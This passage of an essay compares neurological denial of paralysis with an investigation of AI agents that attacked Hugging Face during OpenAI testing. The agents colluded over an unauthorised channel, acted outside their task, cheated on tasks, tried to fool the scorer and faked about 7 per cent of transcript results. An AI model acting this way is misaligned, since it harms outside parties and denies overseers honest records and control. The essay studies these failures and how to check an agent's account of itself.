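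The trial isn't clearly a case of unconscious belief either. P.S. could answer some questions by arranging letters with his left hand, even when only his right hemisphere had seen the questions. His right hemisphere may therefore have been aware of the snow without being able to speak about it. If so, his report failed because a conscious state had no access to speech.

### Denying a paralysis

Some people who lose the use of an arm after a stroke deny that anything is wrong with it. This is a form of anosognosia, a lack of awareness of a deficit caused by brain damage. Porcher's *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?* quotes two conversations that the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran had with such patients.

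Esmerelda told the examiner that she could use her left arm. When he asked her to point at him with it, the arm lay still. He asked whether she was pointing, and she said she had severe arthritis in her shoulder and couldn't move the arm because it hurt. On other occasions she said she had never been very ambidextrous. Mrs Dodds insisted that she was touching his nose with her paralysed hand, and said she could see it less than an inch from his face. When he asked her to clap, she moved only her right hand and said she was clapping. Excuses like Esmerelda's are much more common than claims that the paralysed limb is moving.

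Ramachandran tested whether such patients secretly know about the paralysis. He offered three of them a choice between a one-handed task with a small prize and a two-handed task with a larger one. A person who knew she was paralysed should choose the one-handed task. In 19 trials, the patients almost always chose the two-handed task. Ramachandran concluded that they either had no hidden knowledge of the paralysis or couldn't use it when choosing.

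In the test, the patients acted on what they said, which suggests that they were sincere. But their words and choices agreed because both came from the same false belief, so checking words against deeds, as Ruth's friend would naturally do, would not have revealed the error.

The philosopher Neil Levy nevertheless argues that some patients also believe they are paralysed. He was answering Alfred Mele, who had asked for convincing evidence that a self-deceived person ever believes something and its opposite at once. Mele thinks self-deception needs only a false belief, which the person acquires because a motive biases how she treats the evidence. On Levy's account, a patient believes or strongly suspects that her arm is impaired, and this disturbs her so much that she comes to believe the arm is healthy.

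Part of Levy's evidence comes from a test in which doctors run cold or warm water into the ear canal to stimulate the balance system. Researchers think this arouses parts of the right hemisphere that normally detect anomalies. After the cold-water test, one of Ramachandran's patients admitted that her arm was paralysed and had been for days. Hours later she denied it again. She could hardly have said how long the paralysis had lasted unless her brain had kept some record of it while she was denying it.

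But a record in the brain isn't necessarily a belief, let alone a motive. *Have we vindicated the motivational unconscious yet?* (Billon, 2011) distinguishes motives, which make sense of an action, from mere causes. A judge who asks "Why did you do it?" wants a motive, while a neurophysiologist may want only a cause. Billon counts repression as something a person does for a motive, and compares it to bombing a bridge, which is intended even if the resulting civilian deaths aren't. To establish repression, Levy would need evidence that the patient keeps the paralysis out of mind because it distresses her, and the effect of the water doesn't provide that.

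Levy's reading fits the view that unconscious belief is a departure from conscious belief. On this reading, the patient has a belief that she would ordinarily avow, and a motive explains why she doesn't, much as in Marcus's account of repressed belief. On the rival reading, the stroke has damaged whatever would have let her notice that the arm isn't moving, so she still believes, as she has all her life, that her arms work. This explanation requires neither unconscious belief nor self-deception.

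Most patients who deny a paralysis have an injury to the right side of the brain and have lost the use of the left arm. This favours brain damage over distress as the explanation, because if distress alone explained the denial, people who had lost the use of the right arm should deny it just as often. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because strokes on the left side of the brain often impair speech, and doctors may overlook a denial that a patient can't put into words. Damage and distress could also both contribute.

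Porcher points out that Levy leaves open whether the patient believes that her arm is impaired or only suspects it. This matters because someone can believe that her arm is fine and suspect otherwise without holding contradictory beliefs. Porcher also disputes the assumptions about ordinary psychology that would let Levy infer two conflicting beliefs from conflicting evidence about a patient. Billon suggests that hidden motives are instead feelings that a person really has but can't easily think or talk about. On that view, a patient might feel dread about her arm without being able to say what she dreads.

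Neither reading makes the reasons patients give more trustworthy. Esmerelda blamed arthritis when she failed to move her arm, but her stroke explains the failure. Ramachandran could see at once that something was wrong because the arm lay still in front of him. A doctor has no such visible sign when a patient misreports why she turned down a job.

### Why OpenAI's agents joined an attack

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after finding an unauthorised way to communicate. Each agent was a language model that used software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI let three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine what the agents had done and why.

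Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done. The transcripts included the raw chain of thought, so the investigators could read what an agent had written before it acted.

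To study motives, Wijk and colleagues selected 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. In their chains of thought, 97 agents showed an interest in the scorer, the program that would mark their tasks, 89 showed an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 showed a motive to help other agents. When the researchers assigned each agent one main motive, about 60 per cent wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 per cent wanted solutions or records. They warn that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

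Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it, so they looked for ways to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have passed by simply submitting the answers. Someone who knew how the scoring worked but hadn't read the agents' reasoning would have struggled to explain why they tried to fool the scorer.

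The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. The day before the attack began, most of their messages were already about ways to trick the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could only help the others. Many were already sure that their task was impossible, so they saw no point in looking for a legitimate solution. The chains of thought also show that agents knew the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

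### How confident the investigators could be

Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to sort the motives, and they had no time to check its work carefully. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent gave a malicious software change a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected one.

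Summaries can easily leave out these warnings. In a short summary published the next day under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason for joining but doesn't mention that nobody had carefully checked the classification.

The records were also open to tampering. Some agents had learned to make it look as though they had run a different command, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain faked results. Every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but a more skilful one would have been harder to find. The agents showed little interest in disguising their chain of thought, and one agent wondered whether anyone was logging it. This makes deliberate deception less likely, though the hint experiments show that a chain of thought can omit an influence without any sign of concealment.

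A motive that appears in an agent's reasoning and fits its conduct is better supported than a claim that the agent had no motive. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents had thought about hiding from people rather than from automated checks. That is some evidence that few agents had such plans, but an agent could have had one without writing it down. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This finding is based largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. If a search of such a model's reasoning found no plans to hide, that would be even weaker evidence that it had none.

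The investigation also doesn't give a full account of the causes, because how training had produced the agents' behaviour was outside its scope. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took up requests from strangers on the message board. In Billon's terms, Wijk and colleagues were looking for the agents' motives, not the causes of those motives.

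### Two ways of checking a subject's account

Clinicians and incident investigators both begin with what the subject says, then compare it with conduct and records. Ramachandran listened to the denial, watched the arm and offered the prizes. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and compared it with their messages and actions. Without the self-reports, Ramachandran would have seen only a paralysed arm, and the investigators would not have known what the agents wrongly believed about the scorer.

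Esmerelda gave her explanation after she failed to point, and the shoppers gave theirs after they chose their stockings, whereas the agents wrote much of their reasoning before they acted. Ramachandran could also ask Esmerelda another question or set her a new task, but the investigators had only what the agents had already written.

They also differ in how independent the check is. Esmerelda couldn't change what Ramachandran saw when he looked at her arm. The agents' reasoning and the record of their actions came from the same transcripts, some of which the agents had altered. A model that had taken part in the attack also did much of the reading. Wijk and colleagues reduced this problem by tracing a sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them. This helped show that the records were nearly complete, but not that the agents' stated motives were the real ones.

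If OpenAI restored access to the main model, researchers could test the motives more directly in a sealed copy of the original setting. The agents got their mistaken idea of the scorer from a published paper about the test. Researchers could give some agents the original paper and others a version stating that the scorer checks only the answer. If agents in the second group submitted their answers and did not attack, that would be good evidence that the belief about the scorer had led the others to attack. If the second group attacked as often as the first, the motive that Wijk and colleagues found in most of the transcripts would explain much less than it seems to.
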